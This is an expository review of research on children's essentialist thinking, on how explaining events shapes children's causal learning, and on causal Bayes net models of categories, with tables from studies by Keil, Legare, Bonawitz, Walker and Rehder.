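If children think an animal's identity depends on a hidden essence, they should also think changing its appearance leaves it the same kind of animal. Keil tested this in experiments published in 1989. In the most famous one, an interviewer showed the child a picture of a raccoon and described how doctors operated on it and dyed it until it looked like a skunk. The interviewer then showed the child a picture of the result and asked what it was now. JoVE, which publishes filmed demonstrations of experiments, describes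 a matching story in which a tyre becomes a shoe, and gives the children's ages as five, seven and nine.

Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, estimated Keil's results from his graphs and then repeated part of the study with 45 people. In the table, 1 means the thing had become something else, and 3 means it was still what it had been. The last column is about the offspring the altered animals and plants would have, and 3 there means offspring of the original kind.

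| Group | Animals and other natural kinds | Artifacts | Offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keil, kindergarten | 1.75 | 1.4 | |
| Keil, second grade | 2.5 | 1.2 | |
| Keil, fourth grade | 2.8 | 1.3 | |
| Asplin, age 7 | 1.02 | 1.0 | 1.48 |
| Asplin, age 10 | 1.35 | 1.0 | 1.73 |
| Asplin, adults | 1.78 | 1.0 | 2.27 |

*(Asplin's figures for natural kinds and offspring are for familiar ones, such as a horse changed to look like a zebra.)*

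Both studies found the same pattern. Everyone agreed that an altered artifact had become something new, while older participants were more likely than younger ones to say that an altered animal was still the same kind of animal. But Asplin's scores were far lower than Keil's. Her adults were less inclined than his second graders to say that the raccoon was still a raccoon, and a lack of knowledge about raccoons can't explain that difference.

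The interview methods probably explain much of the difference between Keil's results and Asplin's. Keil's interviewers knew what he expected to find, questioned the children's answers, and seem to have talked longer about animals than about artifacts. Asplin's interviewer followed a strict script and didn't know the hypotheses. As Asplin says, Keil's method may have made children think harder, but it may also have led them to the answer he expected. Her study had only 15 people in each age group, so her figures are rough too.

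The most useful result in Asplin's thesis is that eight people, including four adults, consistently said that the animal had become the new kind but would have babies of the old kind. They treated what an animal is and what it will produce as separate questions. The second question is the causal one, and Asplin thinks it is the better measure of biological understanding. She also included animals that the participants probably didn't know, such as the hoatzin, a tropical bird that climbs trees with its wings. People answered in much the same way about these as about horses and raccoons, so they must have been applying a general belief about animals.

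Keil also told children stories in which nobody had altered the animal. It looked exactly like a skunk but was discovered to have the heart and bones of a raccoon, as well as raccoon parents and babies. The youngest children said that it was a skunk, and children gave more weight to the insides only from about second grade. This seems to contradict the finding that four-year-olds look past appearances. Gelman and Markman answer that the tasks differ. In theirs, a trusted adult tells the child what the animal is, and the child decides what follows. In Keil's, the child has to decide which evidence determines what the animal is, and may have no way of knowing whether hearts count for more than fur. A child can believe that skunks have an essence without knowing how to recognise it. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the youngest children look past appearances mostly when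 an adult has already told them what the animal is.

Young children look past appearances more readily when the change is drastic. According to Gelman, children say by age four or five that a porcupine altered to look like a cactus hasn't become a cactus, but they don't say the same of a raccoon altered to look like a skunk until seven or eight. Foods are a less clear case because many are both natural and processed. In *To Be or Not to Be* (2026), 189 children and adults judged whether things remained the same after various transformations, and their answers about foods differed from those about other things.

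### How language tells children which categories matter

Children expect only some of the things they can name to have an essence. By three or four, for instance, they treat the boundaries between kinds of animal as stricter than those between kinds of artifact. Gelman thinks the way adults talk is an important cue to where children should expect an essence. Adults seldom mention essences outright, even when researchers prompt them to discuss misleading appearances with their children. Instead, they imply them by using names and general statements.

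A name can change what even a two-year-old expects. If somebody calls a pictured pterodactyl a dinosaur, children of that age will infer that it doesn't live in a nest, although it looks like a bird. The form of the words also matters. Gelman and Gail Heyman told five- to seven-year-olds about a girl who ate a lot of carrots. Children who heard her called a "carrot-eater" expected her to keep eating carrots in other circumstances more than children who heard that she "eats carrots whenever she can". The noun seems to have suggested that she was a certain kind of person. In several experiments cited in *The Blicket Within*, a paper on how children connect categories, insides and causal powers, children also expected objects with the same name to have the same effects, even when the objects looked different.

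A generic is a statement about a kind as a whole, such as "birds lay eggs". Children understand and use generics by the age of two or three. Unlike statements with "all", generics can have exceptions and still be accepted as true. People accept "birds lay eggs" even though male birds and chicks don't lay them. As a result, a generic makes the members of a category sound more alike than they are, and meeting an exception does little to correct this. A child who hears that "girls wear pink" and then meets a girl in green has no particular reason to give up the belief.

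Rhodes (2025) argues that children interpret generics about people as a sign of objective, natural differences between groups, and that they can do so whatever the statement is about. If so, saying "girls can be good at football" may reinforce the idea that girls are a fundamentally different kind of person, even when the speaker means to challenge a stereotype. Some of the evidence is correlational. For example, parents who hold more essentialist beliefs use more generics, but their children could pick up those beliefs from the generics or in other ways. Experiments with invented animals and invented groups of people provide much stronger evidence that the words themselves have an effect. They have found that hearing generics about a group makes children more essentialist about it.

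Gelman thinks that children already have a tendency toward essentialism, and that they learn from language which categories to apply it to. She doesn't claim that names and generics create the tendency.

### Different societies and different families

Studies in many societies have found that people treat kinds of animal as having essences, but how people treat human groups varies much more. Vezo adults in Madagascar think a person is Vezo because of what they do for a living and believe in, not because of anything present at birth. Rita Astuti and her colleagues found in 2004 that Vezo children nonetheless tended to treat the difference between the Vezo and another group, the Karany, as inborn. They can't have just copied this from the adults around them. Yet the same children typically did not treat the difference between the Vezo and a third group, the Masikoro, as inborn. Children therefore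 don't think this way about every group, and their surroundings seem to affect which groups they do think about this way.

Family circumstances can matter as well. In 2025, Rebecca Peretz-Lange and Kaebnick studied children aged four to eight, some of whom were adopted or conceived with donated eggs or sperm. They described a child who was born to one set of parents and raised by another, and asked which parents the child would resemble in hair colour, language, personality, interests and intelligence. The other children were three times as likely as the adopted and donor-conceived children to choose the birth parents. They also chose them more often with age, whereas adopted and donor-conceived children chose them less often. The birth parents are the right answer for hair colour but the wrong one for language, so how often children chose them doesn't by itself measure their accuracy. Nobody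 knows yet whether the difference comes from what parents tell their children, what the children see in their own families, or what they would like to be true.

Krista Byers-Heinlein and Bianca Garcia found in 2015 that five- and six-year-olds who had learned a second language after the age of three were less likely than other children to think that a person's language is inborn, or that an animal's sounds and physical traits are. About half of them consistently said that an animal would take after the parents that raised it, while the other half consistently chose the birth parents. Children who had spoken two languages from birth gave much the same answers as those who spoke only one. Discovering that a language is learned seems to have changed what some of the later learners believed about animals too, as one would expect if beliefs about people and animals are connected like parts of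 a theory. This is one study, though, and families whose children learn a second language later may differ from others in ways that also matter.

People who agree that there is an essence may disagree about what it is. Sandra Waxman and her colleagues found in 2007 that Menominee children, who are Native American, were more likely than children in three non-Native communities to think that blood carries the essence.

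### Where does essentialism come from?

Evidence from preschool children, and from societies with little industry or schooling, makes it very unlikely that people need modern science to become essentialists. The philosopher Jerry Fodor suggested in 1998 that people became essentialists only after science had shown them that things really do have hidden structures. If so, somebody who has never heard of microscopes or genes should have no such belief.

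The anthropologist Scott Atran proposed instead that essentialism belongs to an innate system for reasoning about living things, which people later extend to human groups by analogy. This fits the finding that people everywhere think this way about animals. However, young children also expect samples of nonliving substances such as gold or salt to share hidden properties. There is also no evidence that they attribute essences to animals before they attribute them to girls and boys. If anything, children are more essentialist about gender than adults are.

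Others have traced essentialism to language, since using one word for many different mountains might suggest that the mountains have something in common. But people also have words for cups and tables, and they don't suppose that a cup has an inborn nature. Infants and great apes also show signs of something similar. By 13 or 14 months, infants pay more attention to an object's deeper, causal features than to its surface, and great apes can track what kind of thing something is despite a change in its appearance. Gelman regards both lines of evidence as uncertain, but if they hold up, at least part of essentialism must precede language.

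Gelman herself attributes essentialism to several general abilities, each of which children also use for other things. One is the assumption that everything has a cause. It leads a child to suppose that something makes all birds have feathers, and also to look for a hidden button or an invisible battery when a toy moves by itself. Another is the habit of explaining things by their own qualities. People assume, for example, that we drink orange juice at breakfast because of something about orange juice, rather than because of history or advertising. Children also notice which features go together, distinguish appearance from reality, care about where things came from, and accept what experts tell them. All of these apply to a category such as "tiger" and together produce a strong belief in a hidden essence, whereas only some apply to "cup".

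This would explain why the different parts of essentialism don't always occur together. For example, first graders who learn that a characteristic is inborn do not infer that it can't change, as they should if both judgments came from a single belief about essences. It would also explain why children apply essentialism to gold as well as to tigers, and why experience can weaken it. But Gelman says the exact list of abilities is still open to debate, and an explanation that can add or drop an ability to suit each new finding is hard to refute. A good test would be to measure the abilities separately in the same children and see whether those who have more of them are more essentialist. If several of the abilities made no difference, that would count against the explanation.

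Essentialism affects what people later learn. Natural selection works on differences between members of the same species, and someone who thinks all tigers are alike underneath will tend to overlook those differences. Andrew Shtulman and Laura Schulz found in 2008 that children aged four to nine and adults greatly underestimated how much members of a species vary, and that those who did so were more likely to misunderstand evolution, for instance by thinking that individual animals gradually change during their lives. This correlation is some of the better evidence that essentialism works like a theory, because it connects a belief about what animals are to mistakes about how they change. Teaching can correct these mistakes. In 2014, Deborah Kelemen and her colleagues used simple, direct explanations to teach five- to eight-year-olds the principles of natural selection, and the children learned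 them.

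## How does explaining an event change what a child learns?

The children whom Kelemen taught about natural selection learned from adults' explanations, but children also make up their own. Busch, Willard and Legare write in *Explanation scaffolds causal learning and problem solving in childhood* that explanations are already common when two- and three-year-olds talk with their parents. In this research, explaining means trying to understand what causes something by saying how it works or what it is for. If concepts depend on folk theories, a child who works out why something happened may be changing her theory as well as revealing it.

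### Starters, stoppers and do-nothings

A child who sees several things happen at once might first explain what she already understands, which would help her consolidate it, or what she didn't expect, which might teach her something new. *Inconsistency With Prior Knowledge Triggers Children's Causal Explanatory Reasoning* (Legare, Gelman and Wellman, 2010) tested 80 preschoolers to see which they would explain first.

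The researchers built wooden boxes with lights inside, modelled on the blicket detector, a toy machine that seems to respond when certain blocks touch it. A hidden switch controlled the lights, but the blocks seemed to control them. In the main study, 48 children aged three to five learned that a "starter" turned an unlit box on, a "stopper" turned a lit box off, and a "do-nothing" had no effect. Blocks of the same type looked alike. The experimenter then put two blocks on two boxes at once and asked, "Why did that happen?", without saying which box she meant.

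In the crucial trials one of the two blocks did something unexpected, but both boxes ended up in the same state:

| Both boxes at the start | Both boxes at the end | Block that behaved as expected | Block that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | Starter | Do-nothing |
| Off | Off | Do-nothing | Starter |
| On | Off | Stopper | Do-nothing |
| On | On | Do-nothing | Stopper |

This matters because children might simply prefer to explain changes or failures. In the top row both boxes change and neither fails to light, so a child who talks about the do-nothing first must have another reason. When the children saw pairs in which both blocks behaved normally, 71% of the time they first explained the box that changed, so they do tend to explain changes when nothing is amiss. They did not show the same tendency for failures to light. When a starter lit its box and a do-nothing left the other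 one dark, 69% of first explanations were about the lit box.

In the crucial trials, children looked first at the unexpected result 93% of the time and explained it first 80% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The age groups did not differ reliably. A third of the children offered an explanation at least once before being asked, and 81% of these unprompted explanations also began with the unexpected result, so the children weren't just guessing what the experimenter wanted to hear.

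The names could have caused the effect, since a "starter" that doesn't start anything contradicts its own name. So Legare and her colleagues repeated the study with 32 three- and four-year-olds, using names such as "toma" that don't describe what a block does. The children still explained the surprise first 76% of the time.

Many children explained the surprise by moving the block to another category: "It's really a starter; it only looks like a do-nothing." Such answers rose from 16% of explanations at age three to 53% at age five. Others said the block or the box was faulty, for instance that it was broken or had no batteries. A few thought the experimenter had put the block on the wrong box. The youngest children in Keil's studies went by appearances when they had to decide for themselves what an animal was, but some three- and four-year-olds here used what a block did to decide for themselves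 that it was not what it looked like.

The experimenters controlled which block behaved unexpectedly, so this is good evidence that unexpected events cause children to explain. Legare and colleagues also suggest that explaining helps children make discoveries, but they acknowledge that they did not test whether the children learned anything. Some of the explanations seem instead to defend what the child already believed. A child who says the starter is broken can still believe that starters turn boxes on. The children had also held this belief for only a few minutes, and they may treat a rule about toy blocks differently from something they have believed for years.

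### Learning how a toy works

To test whether explaining helps children learn, researchers have to ask some children to explain and not others. Robert Siegler found in 1995 that prompting children to explain could speed up their understanding of conservation, the problem Piaget studied with glasses of water. But in much of this earlier work, the children explained why an answer was correct, so they might have learned from being told the answer rather than from explaining it.

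Legare and Lombrozo (2014), in *Selective effects of explanation on learning during early childhood*, avoided this by giving no feedback. They showed 95 children aged three to five a toy with five interlocking gears, a crank and a fan. Some gears had extra parts on top that did nothing. The experimenter turned the crank to make the fan spin, then asked half the children, "Can you tell me how this works?" She told the other half, "Let's look at this!" All the children had 40 seconds.

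The experimenter then secretly removed a small pink gear. The children had to choose one of five parts to make the toy work again. The correct part had the same size and shape as the missing gear but a different colour. They also had to choose the gear that matched the original's colour from five gears of the right size and shape. Finally, they tried to rebuild the toy.

| Children who succeeded at | Observed | Asked to explain |
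|---|---|---|
| Choosing a gear that would work | 23% | 50% |
| Rebuilding the toy so that it worked | 26% | 54% |
| Choosing the gear of the original colour | 34% | 25% |
| Putting all the extra parts back on the right gears | 55% | 21% |

The children who had to explain learned much more about how the toy worked. The harm to their memory is less clear. The children who only looked did barely better at remembering the colour than the 20% expected from guessing, so explaining could not have lowered that score much. The harm was mostly to memory for the extra parts, and only among the younger children. Four-year-olds' success at replacing these parts was 81% if they only looked and 13% if they explained, while five-year-olds who explained did slightly better than those who didn't. The wording of the question may also have mattered, because "how this works" directs a child's attention to the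 mechanism. A child might have learned as much from the instruction "Watch how this works" without explaining anything.

In another study, Legare and Lombrozo tried to deal with this by saying only "Explain the machine to me" or "Describe the machine to me" to 87 children aged three to six. The children seem to have treated these as the same request. About as many explained the machine in one group as in the other, and the wording made no difference to what they learned. The researchers instead compared the 38 children who happened to explain with the 49 who didn't. The explainers knew more about the mechanism, and 84% of them built a working machine out of new parts, compared with 55% of the others. Their memory for the irrelevant details was not reliably better or worse.

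This result is only a correlation. A child who already understands gears can explain the toy and rebuild it, even if explaining taught her nothing. Older children were more likely to explain, and although the advantage held within each age group, children of the same age can differ a good deal in what they know about gears.

Other experiments support both the benefit and the cost. Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues (2014) asked preschoolers to explain why blocks did or did not set off a machine. These children were more likely than a control group to reason from the causal properties the blocks shared rather than from how they looked, and they remembered less about the blocks' appearance. They reasoned this way even when their explanations mentioned only appearance, so the benefit can't come just from finding the right explanation and applying it.

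### From explanation to experiment

In *The Contributions of Explanation and Exploration to Children's Scientific Reasoning* (2014), Legare proposes that children explain and explore in a cycle. An unexpected event shows a child that something she believes is wrong or incomplete. To explain it, she has to suggest a cause, which gives her a hypothesis. She can test this by playing with the object and revise it if the result contradicts it. For example, a girl who sees an object called a "do-nothing" light up a box might decide that it is really a "starter" and try it on another box. If that box stays dark, she may begin to suspect that the first box was the cause instead.

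The main evidence linking explanation to exploration comes from *Exploring Explanation* (Legare, 2012), a study of 80 children aged two to six. The kind of explanation a child gave for an unexpected result predicted how the child then explored, how often they tested hypotheses without being asked, and whether they changed their explanation when the evidence went against it. But the children chose their own explanations, so those who explained well may also have been more curious or more able in general. The kind of explanation predicted the kind of exploration only when the result was unexpected, which is some evidence against this, since general ability would probably produce a similar link for expected results.

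The evidence that puzzling events make children explore is stronger, because experimenters can control what each child sees. In *Serious fun*, Schulz and Bonawitz (2007) found that preschoolers usually prefer a new toy to a familiar one, but keep exploring the familiar one if they have seen it work in a way that leaves the cause unclear. In *Word, thought, and deed*, Schulz and others report that children of about four explore more when an object's effects don't fit the kind of object it is. Neither finding depends on the children explaining anything, so a puzzling event could lead to both explanation and exploration without one guiding the other. To show a cycle, researchers would have to change how children explain and see whether their exploration changes too.

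Children change their explanations when they learn more. In Legare, Schult and colleagues, *Young children revise explanations in response to new evidence* (2016), three- to six-year-olds watched one person act according to a stated preference and another act against it. They tended to explain the inconsistent person first, as with the light boxes. When they received new evidence, they revised their explanations, and some moved from a psychological explanation to a biological one. In these studies, though, the experimenters supplied the new evidence, so the children didn't have to find it themselves, which would be the most demanding part of the cycle. Legare notes that preschoolers do not consistently test hypotheses systematically.

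### Blocks that balance in the wrong place

In all these studies of machines, the children's beliefs were about toys they had just encountered. Bonawitz, van Schijndel and colleagues wanted to study beliefs that children already held, so in *Children balance theories and evidence in exploration, explanation, and learning* (2012) they chose beliefs about balance. Annette Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder had found in 1974 that at about six, children come to believe that a block balances at its middle, even if one end is heavier. By seven or eight, they take the weight into account.

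The researchers asked six- and seven-year-olds to balance three lopsided blocks, and caught each block before the child could see whether it stayed up. Thirty-two children always tried the middle, and 28 always tried a point nearer the heavy end. (The researchers left out 35 others whose answers varied.) The experimenter then pretended to balance another lopsided block. She placed it either at its middle or at its centre of mass, with a hidden magnet to hold it up in both cases. She also put out a new toy and left the child to play for a minute. The children played with the block for the following average times:

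| What the child believed | Block balanced at its middle | Block balanced at its centre of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks balance at the middle | 24 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Blocks balance nearer the heavy end | 38 seconds | 25 seconds |

Children of almost the same age saw a block balanced in the same way, and those who found it surprising explored it for longer. Four- and five-year-olds, who had no settled belief about balance, tended to prefer a new toy regardless of where the block was balanced.

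Most of the older children discovered the magnet while they were playing. The experimenter then asked why the block stayed up. Among the children who believed in weight, 71% mentioned the magnet when the block had balanced at its middle, but only 14% did when it had balanced where they expected. The magnet explained both results equally well, so they seem to have mentioned it mainly when they needed it to protect their belief. Those who didn't mention it often found another way to keep their belief. One said that although one side was smaller, "it must weigh the same".

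The children who believed that a block balances at its middle did not fit the pattern, because about half of them mentioned the magnet whether or not the block violated their belief. Bonawitz and her colleagues tested 32 more children with this belief. These children first practised giving explanations and were shown how magnets work, and they did not play with the block. This time 63% mentioned the magnet when the block violated their belief, compared with fewer than 20% when it didn't. This matched the prediction, but the researchers had changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which of them mattered.

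Children who explain a surprise away can be right to keep their belief, even though Legare's cycle ends with changing it. These children noticed an anomaly, explored it and explained it correctly, since the magnet was holding the block up. Those who thought balance depends on weight were also right, and would have been worse off if one misleading block had changed their minds. It is often sensible to doubt a strange observation before giving up a belief that has worked well, as scientists do when they check their instruments after an odd reading.

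A third experiment tested whether children give up a belief when there is no magnet at the balancing point to explain the evidence away. Sixteen children who believed that blocks balance at the middle played with a block that balanced only at its centre of mass. Afterwards, 10 of them tried to balance a different block nearer its heavy end. None of the 16 children whose block balanced at the middle did so. Evidence from play can therefore change what children predict.

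Bonawitz and her colleagues also conclude that children are less willing to change their predictions when they can blame a magnet. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. In the original experiment, where there was a magnet, 6 of the 16 children in the same position had changed their predictions. The difference between 6 and 10 could easily be chance. The researchers get a clearer result by dividing those 16 children by what they did while playing. Eight had tried and failed to balance the block at its middle, and six of them changed their predictions. The other eight had seen only what the magnet could explain, and none of them changed. But only the first group had seen the block fail to balance at its middle, and that alone might have changed their minds.

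The study shows that beliefs affect both how long children explore and how they explain. It can't show that explaining guides exploration or revision, because every child was asked to explain, and only after playing.

In *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* (2025), participants saw on-screen evidence that contradicted basic expectations and had to explain it. Adults who accepted the evidence in their explanations were more likely than those who explained it away to answer later questions in line with it. The children's results were noisier. This is again a correlation, and people may accept the evidence in their explanations because they have already changed their minds.

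### When explaining strengthens an old belief

Walker, Lombrozo and colleagues found in *Explaining Constrains Causal Learning in Childhood* (2017) that explaining sometimes makes children respond less well to evidence. In three experiments, 114 five-year-olds watched an experimenter put eight blocks, one at a time, on a machine that played music for four of them. After each block, the experimenter asked some children, chosen at random, why the machine had or hadn't played. She asked the others only whether it had.

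In one experiment, explaining made children more responsive to the evidence. Each block had two coloured parts. The colour of one part predicted the music for all eight blocks, and the colour of the other for only six. The children then answered two questions for which the two parts predicted different answers. Those who had explained what happened followed the more predictive part on 1.34 of the 2 questions on average, compared with 0.98 for those who had only reported it.

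In another experiment, a block's colour and size predicted the music equally well. Five-year-olds tend to think that a big, heavy block is more likely to make something happen. On average, the children who explained chose by colour on 0.72 of the 2 questions, compared with 1.28 for the others. Explaining therefore made children rely more on what they already believed.

The third experiment set a colour rule that fitted all eight blocks against a size rule that fitted only six but matched what children already believed. Children who explained followed the colour rule on an average of 1.22 questions, compared with 1.78 for the others. The explainers still preferred colour overall, but explaining made them less likely to follow the rule that best fitted the evidence.

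To judge how much the children should have trusted colour, Walker and her colleagues used Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. They asked 18 other five-year-olds to predict what each block would do, and estimated from the answers that children start out giving a 51% probability to the rule that large blocks play music. This leaves about 16% for the rule that blue blocks do. They also estimated that children allow a 6% chance that any block will break the true rule. Six of the blocks fit both rules and so don't favour either. Each of the other two fits the colour rule and breaks the size rule, which makes it 0.94/0.06, or almost 16, times as likely if the colour rule is true. The odds in favour of colour are therefore:

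(0.163 / 0.51) × (0.94 / 0.06)² ≈ 0.32 × 245 ≈ 79

Odds of 79 to 1 are a probability of 98.7%, even though the starting odds favoured size by about three to one. The children who only reported what happened came much closer to this figure than those who explained it. By this standard, explaining made children give too much weight to what they already believed.

Walker and colleagues think a single preference explains all three results: a child who tries to explain something looks for a hypothesis with broad "scope", meaning one that accounts for as many observations as possible. These include past observations, which are part of the reason she believes that big things have big effects. The idea is hard to test when evidence and belief conflict, because it could account for either result. The children moved towards size, which may have had the broader scope across everything they had ever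 seen. If they had moved towards colour, that could have been because colour had the broader scope among the blocks in front of them. We can't make a firm prediction without knowing how much past experience each child was counting. The researchers also suggest that size gave children more of a sense of how the machine might work, which would be a different reason for preferring it.

The children's explanations in the third experiment show how a belief can recover after counterevidence. Most explanations of the early blocks were about size. When the two exceptions appeared, 44% of the children switched to colour. Then two more blocks fitted both rules, and explanations based on size became more common again. Four children said throughout that the cause was something inside the block, such as batteries or a magnet. They had no need to revise this explanation, because something hidden inside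 a block could account for any result. Four children are too few to prove much, but their example suggests that the readiness to believe in hidden causes, which helps children look past appearances, can also make a belief hard to disprove.

### Can a prompt to explain improve children's tests?

Hermansen, Mathisen and Ronfard (2024), in *When children can explain why they believe a claim*, came close to testing the middle step of Legare's cycle directly. They told 174 Norwegian children aged four to seven surprising things, for instance that the smallest of three rocks was much heavier than the others, and asked whether this was true, how sure they were, and how they would find out. For the rocks, the right test is to compare the weights of all three. Half the children also had to say why they were sure or unsure before they suggested a test.

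Asking children for a reason did not help them think of a better test. Among the children who were asked, however, those who could give a plausible reason suggested better tests, even after the researchers controlled for how well each child could recognise a good test in a list. Similarly, in the gears study, children who explained did better, but a neutral request to explain made no difference. This pattern suggests that much of the link between explaining and testing may come from what children already understand.

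The result doesn't rule out the cycle. Hermansen and her colleagues planned the study to detect a small-to-medium effect, so asking for reasons might still help a little. The children were also giving reasons for doubting what an adult had said, and they described their tests without carrying them out. A child who has just seen a starter fail is explaining something she saw, and she can test her explanation with the starter in her hand.

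Museums are a more natural setting, where children can handle things as they explain them. McHugh, Callanan and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining and Exploring the Dynamics of Parent–Child Interactions and Children's Causal Reasoning*, studied how 109 pairs of parents and children talked and explored at an exhibit in San Jose. Observing families can show which kinds of talk and play go together, but not which causes which. In an earlier study, described by Busch and colleagues, Aiyana Willard and others prompted some parents at a gear exhibit to ask their children for explanations. Those children explained more and spent more time spinning the gears. This is some evidence that asking for explanations encourages exploration, though a child can spin gears for a long time without testing anything. Children who spent longer fixing gears that didn't turn also did better on later tasks, including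 remembering a gear's colour.

Parents can also explain the gears themselves, which is quicker, but children may then discover less on their own. In a 2011 study by Bonawitz and others, children who had heard an adult explain how a toy worked discovered fewer of the other things it could do.

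## Can a folk theory be written as a causal model?

Gopnik and Wellman use the causal model, also called a causal Bayes net, to describe more precisely what form a theory takes in the mind. A causal model is a kind of diagram that philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists developed in the 1980s and 1990s. Its arrows run from causes to effects, and probabilities attached to the arrows show how often each effect follows.

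Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues (2004), in *A theory of causal learning in children*, propose that young children build "causal maps" of this kind, similar to the spatial maps that animals form. A rat that has learned a maze by one route can find its way from a new starting point, and a child with a causal map could similarly work out what an action would do before trying it. They claim that children's unconscious learning gives roughly the answers that the mathematics would, without the children having to picture arrows or multiply fractions.

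### One cause and one effect

Imagine an animal called the vesk. Three-quarters of vesks have a certain substance in their blood, which tends to make them glow. A vesk with the substance glows with a probability of 0.8. One without it glows with a probability of 0.2, because something else, such as diet, occasionally has the same effect. The causal graph for this little theory has one arrow:

substance → glow

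We calculate how common each combination of features is by multiplying the probability of the cause by the probability of the effect given that cause. The last column shows what the figures would be if 75% of vesks still had the substance and 65% still glowed, but the two features were independent.

| Substance | Glow | Calculation | Probability | If unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.75 × 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
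| Yes | No | 0.75 × 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| No | Yes | 0.25 × 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| No | No | 0.25 × 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Larger graphs work the same way. Each feature's probability depends only on its direct causes, and multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of the whole combination. Mathematicians call this factorizing the joint probability, and it saves a lot of memory. Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways, so storing each combination's probability separately would take 1,023 numbers (the last one follows from the rest). If no feature has more than one direct cause, 19 numbers are enough.

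The saving depends on the Markov condition, which assumes that once we know a feature's direct causes, we can learn more about it only from its effects. People often violate this assumption when they reason about causes.

### Seeing a glow and making one

Suppose a biologist sees a vesk glowing in the dark. Out of every 100 vesks, 65 glow, and 60 of those have the substance, so the glow is good evidence of it:

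P(substance given glow) = 0.60 / 0.65 ≈ 0.92

Now suppose she picks a vesk at random and covers it in luminous paint. It glows, but this tells her nothing about its blood:

P(substance given do(glow)) = 0.75

The "do" is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention, an action that sets a feature from outside. To work out its effects, we delete every arrow that leads into the feature, because its usual causes no longer determine it, and leave the rest of the graph unchanged. If the biologist instead injects a vesk with the substance, we delete nothing, because no arrow leads into the substance. The probability of a glow is then 0.8, the same as for a vesk that she finds with the substance already in its blood.

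The same table also fits the opposite theory, in which glowing produces the substance. In that theory, 65% of vesks glow, and the substance is present in 92% of those that glow and 43% of those that don't. The four combinations are as common as before. But now making a vesk glow would raise its chance of having the substance to 92%, while injecting it with the substance would leave its chance of glowing at 65%. As with nests and eggs, the biologist can't tell which theory is right by observing these two features alone, however many vesks she watches. She could find out by using paint to make some vesks glow and checking whether the substance becomes more common among them.

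Judging the raccoon in Keil's story takes the same kind of inference. If people think of an animal's essence as a hidden cause of its appearance, they should infer that an animal that looks like a skunk probably has a skunk's essence. But if surgery and dye produced the appearance, it is no longer evidence about the essence, and they should conclude that the animal is still a raccoon. Children who say that it has become a skunk may not believe in an essence, or they may believe in one and treat the altered appearance as ordinary evidence of it.

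*A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) describes a similar difference between two ways of supposing. If we suppose that a vesk does glow, we revise our beliefs as though we had learned that it glows, including our beliefs about why. If we suppose that it were glowing, we hold its history fixed and change only our beliefs about what the glow would affect.

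We can also use a causal model to work out what would have happened under different conditions, such as whether a glowing vesk that has the substance would have glowed without it. To match the figures above, suppose the substance produces a glow with probability 0.75 and other causes do so with probability 0.2. A vesk with the substance then stays dark only if both fail, which happens 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of the time. Since this one did glow, the chance that another cause was at work rises from 20% to 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%, which is therefore the chance that it would have glowed without the substance.

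### Which animals belong to the category?

A causal model can also be used to classify. Rehder, in *Causal Categorization with Bayes Nets*, proposes that people judge something a good member of a category to the extent that the category's causal model was likely to produce it. Applied to vesks, this makes two predictions that a simple prototype does not. First, a missing cause should lower an animal's rating more than a missing effect, so an animal that has the substance but doesn't glow (0.15) should seem a better vesk than one that glows without the substance (0.05). Second, an animal with neither feature (0.20) should seem better than either, whereas a prototype that adds up typical features would rank it last.

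Rehder tested predictions like these on 108 students at the University of Illinois. Each learned about one invented category, such as Lake Victoria shrimp, with four features that an animal could have or lack. Some were told that one feature caused the other three. They might read that a large amount of a neurotransmitter causes a long-lasting flight response, along with an explanation of why. Others learned the features but no causal links. The students then rated, from 0 to 100, how well every possible combination of features fitted the category.

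| Features the animal had | One feature causes the others | No causes mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 90.8 | 75.6 |
| The cause and two of its effects (average) | 63.8 | 69.9 |
| None | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| The cause only | 44.5 | 67.0 |
| All three effects without the cause | 39.4 | 67.6 |

*(In the last column, "the cause" is the same feature, but the students didn't know that it caused anything.)*

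Both predictions were correct. Losing the cause lowered ratings far more than losing an effect did, and an animal with none of the four features was rated higher than one with three. Students who hadn't heard about the causes also rated the animal with no features higher, but by 3 points, compared with 21 for students who knew the causes. So a small part of that result has some other explanation.

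Rehder reports that the causal model reproduced the ratings closely. For the rows of the table, it gave 89.6, 65.6, 61.7, 44.1 and 38.1. He adjusted four numbers to fit each student's 16 ratings, which makes a good fit easier to get. The order of the ratings is therefore better evidence than how closely the model matched them.

### Do causes always matter more?

Woo-kyoung Ahn and her colleagues use the term "causal status effect" for the greater weight people give to features that cause other features. In an experiment published in 2000, they described imaginary animals called roobans, which tend to eat fruit, have sticky feet and build nests in trees. Some people also learned that eating fruit tends to give roobans sticky feet, and that sticky feet let them build in trees. These people then judged how likely an animal was to be a rooban if it lacked just one of these features. They thought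 it least likely if the animal didn't eat fruit, more likely if it didn't have sticky feet, and most likely if it didn't build nests in trees.

Roobans are invented, so the people in the experiment knew only what they had just read about them. In research published in 2002, Nancy Kim and Ahn therefore studied practising clinical psychologists, who already had their own theories about mental disorders. The clinicians drew diagrams of how the symptoms of a disorder affect one another. When they later diagnosed hypothetical patients, they gave more weight to the symptoms that were causally central in their diagrams, even though diagnosis under the official manual mostly involves counting symptoms regardless of their causes. This is some of the best evidence that causal beliefs affect classification outside the laboratory.

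Ahn's explanation that a feature is more important when other features depend on it does not fully account for Rehder's results. On its own, it implies that an effect should never matter more than its causes. But Rehder taught some of his students that three features each caused a fourth, and these students rated an animal 33.8 if it had all three causes but lacked the effect, compared with an average of 73.8 if it had the effect but lacked one cause.

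The causal model explains why. An animal with all three causes but no effect is very unlikely, because every cause must have failed at once. When an animal has the effect and two of its causes, no third cause is needed to explain the effect. The ratings of animals with the effect also fit this reasoning. They rose from 26.3 with no causes to about 57 with one, about 74 with two, and about 91 with three. The first cause raised the rating most, because it was enough to explain the effect.

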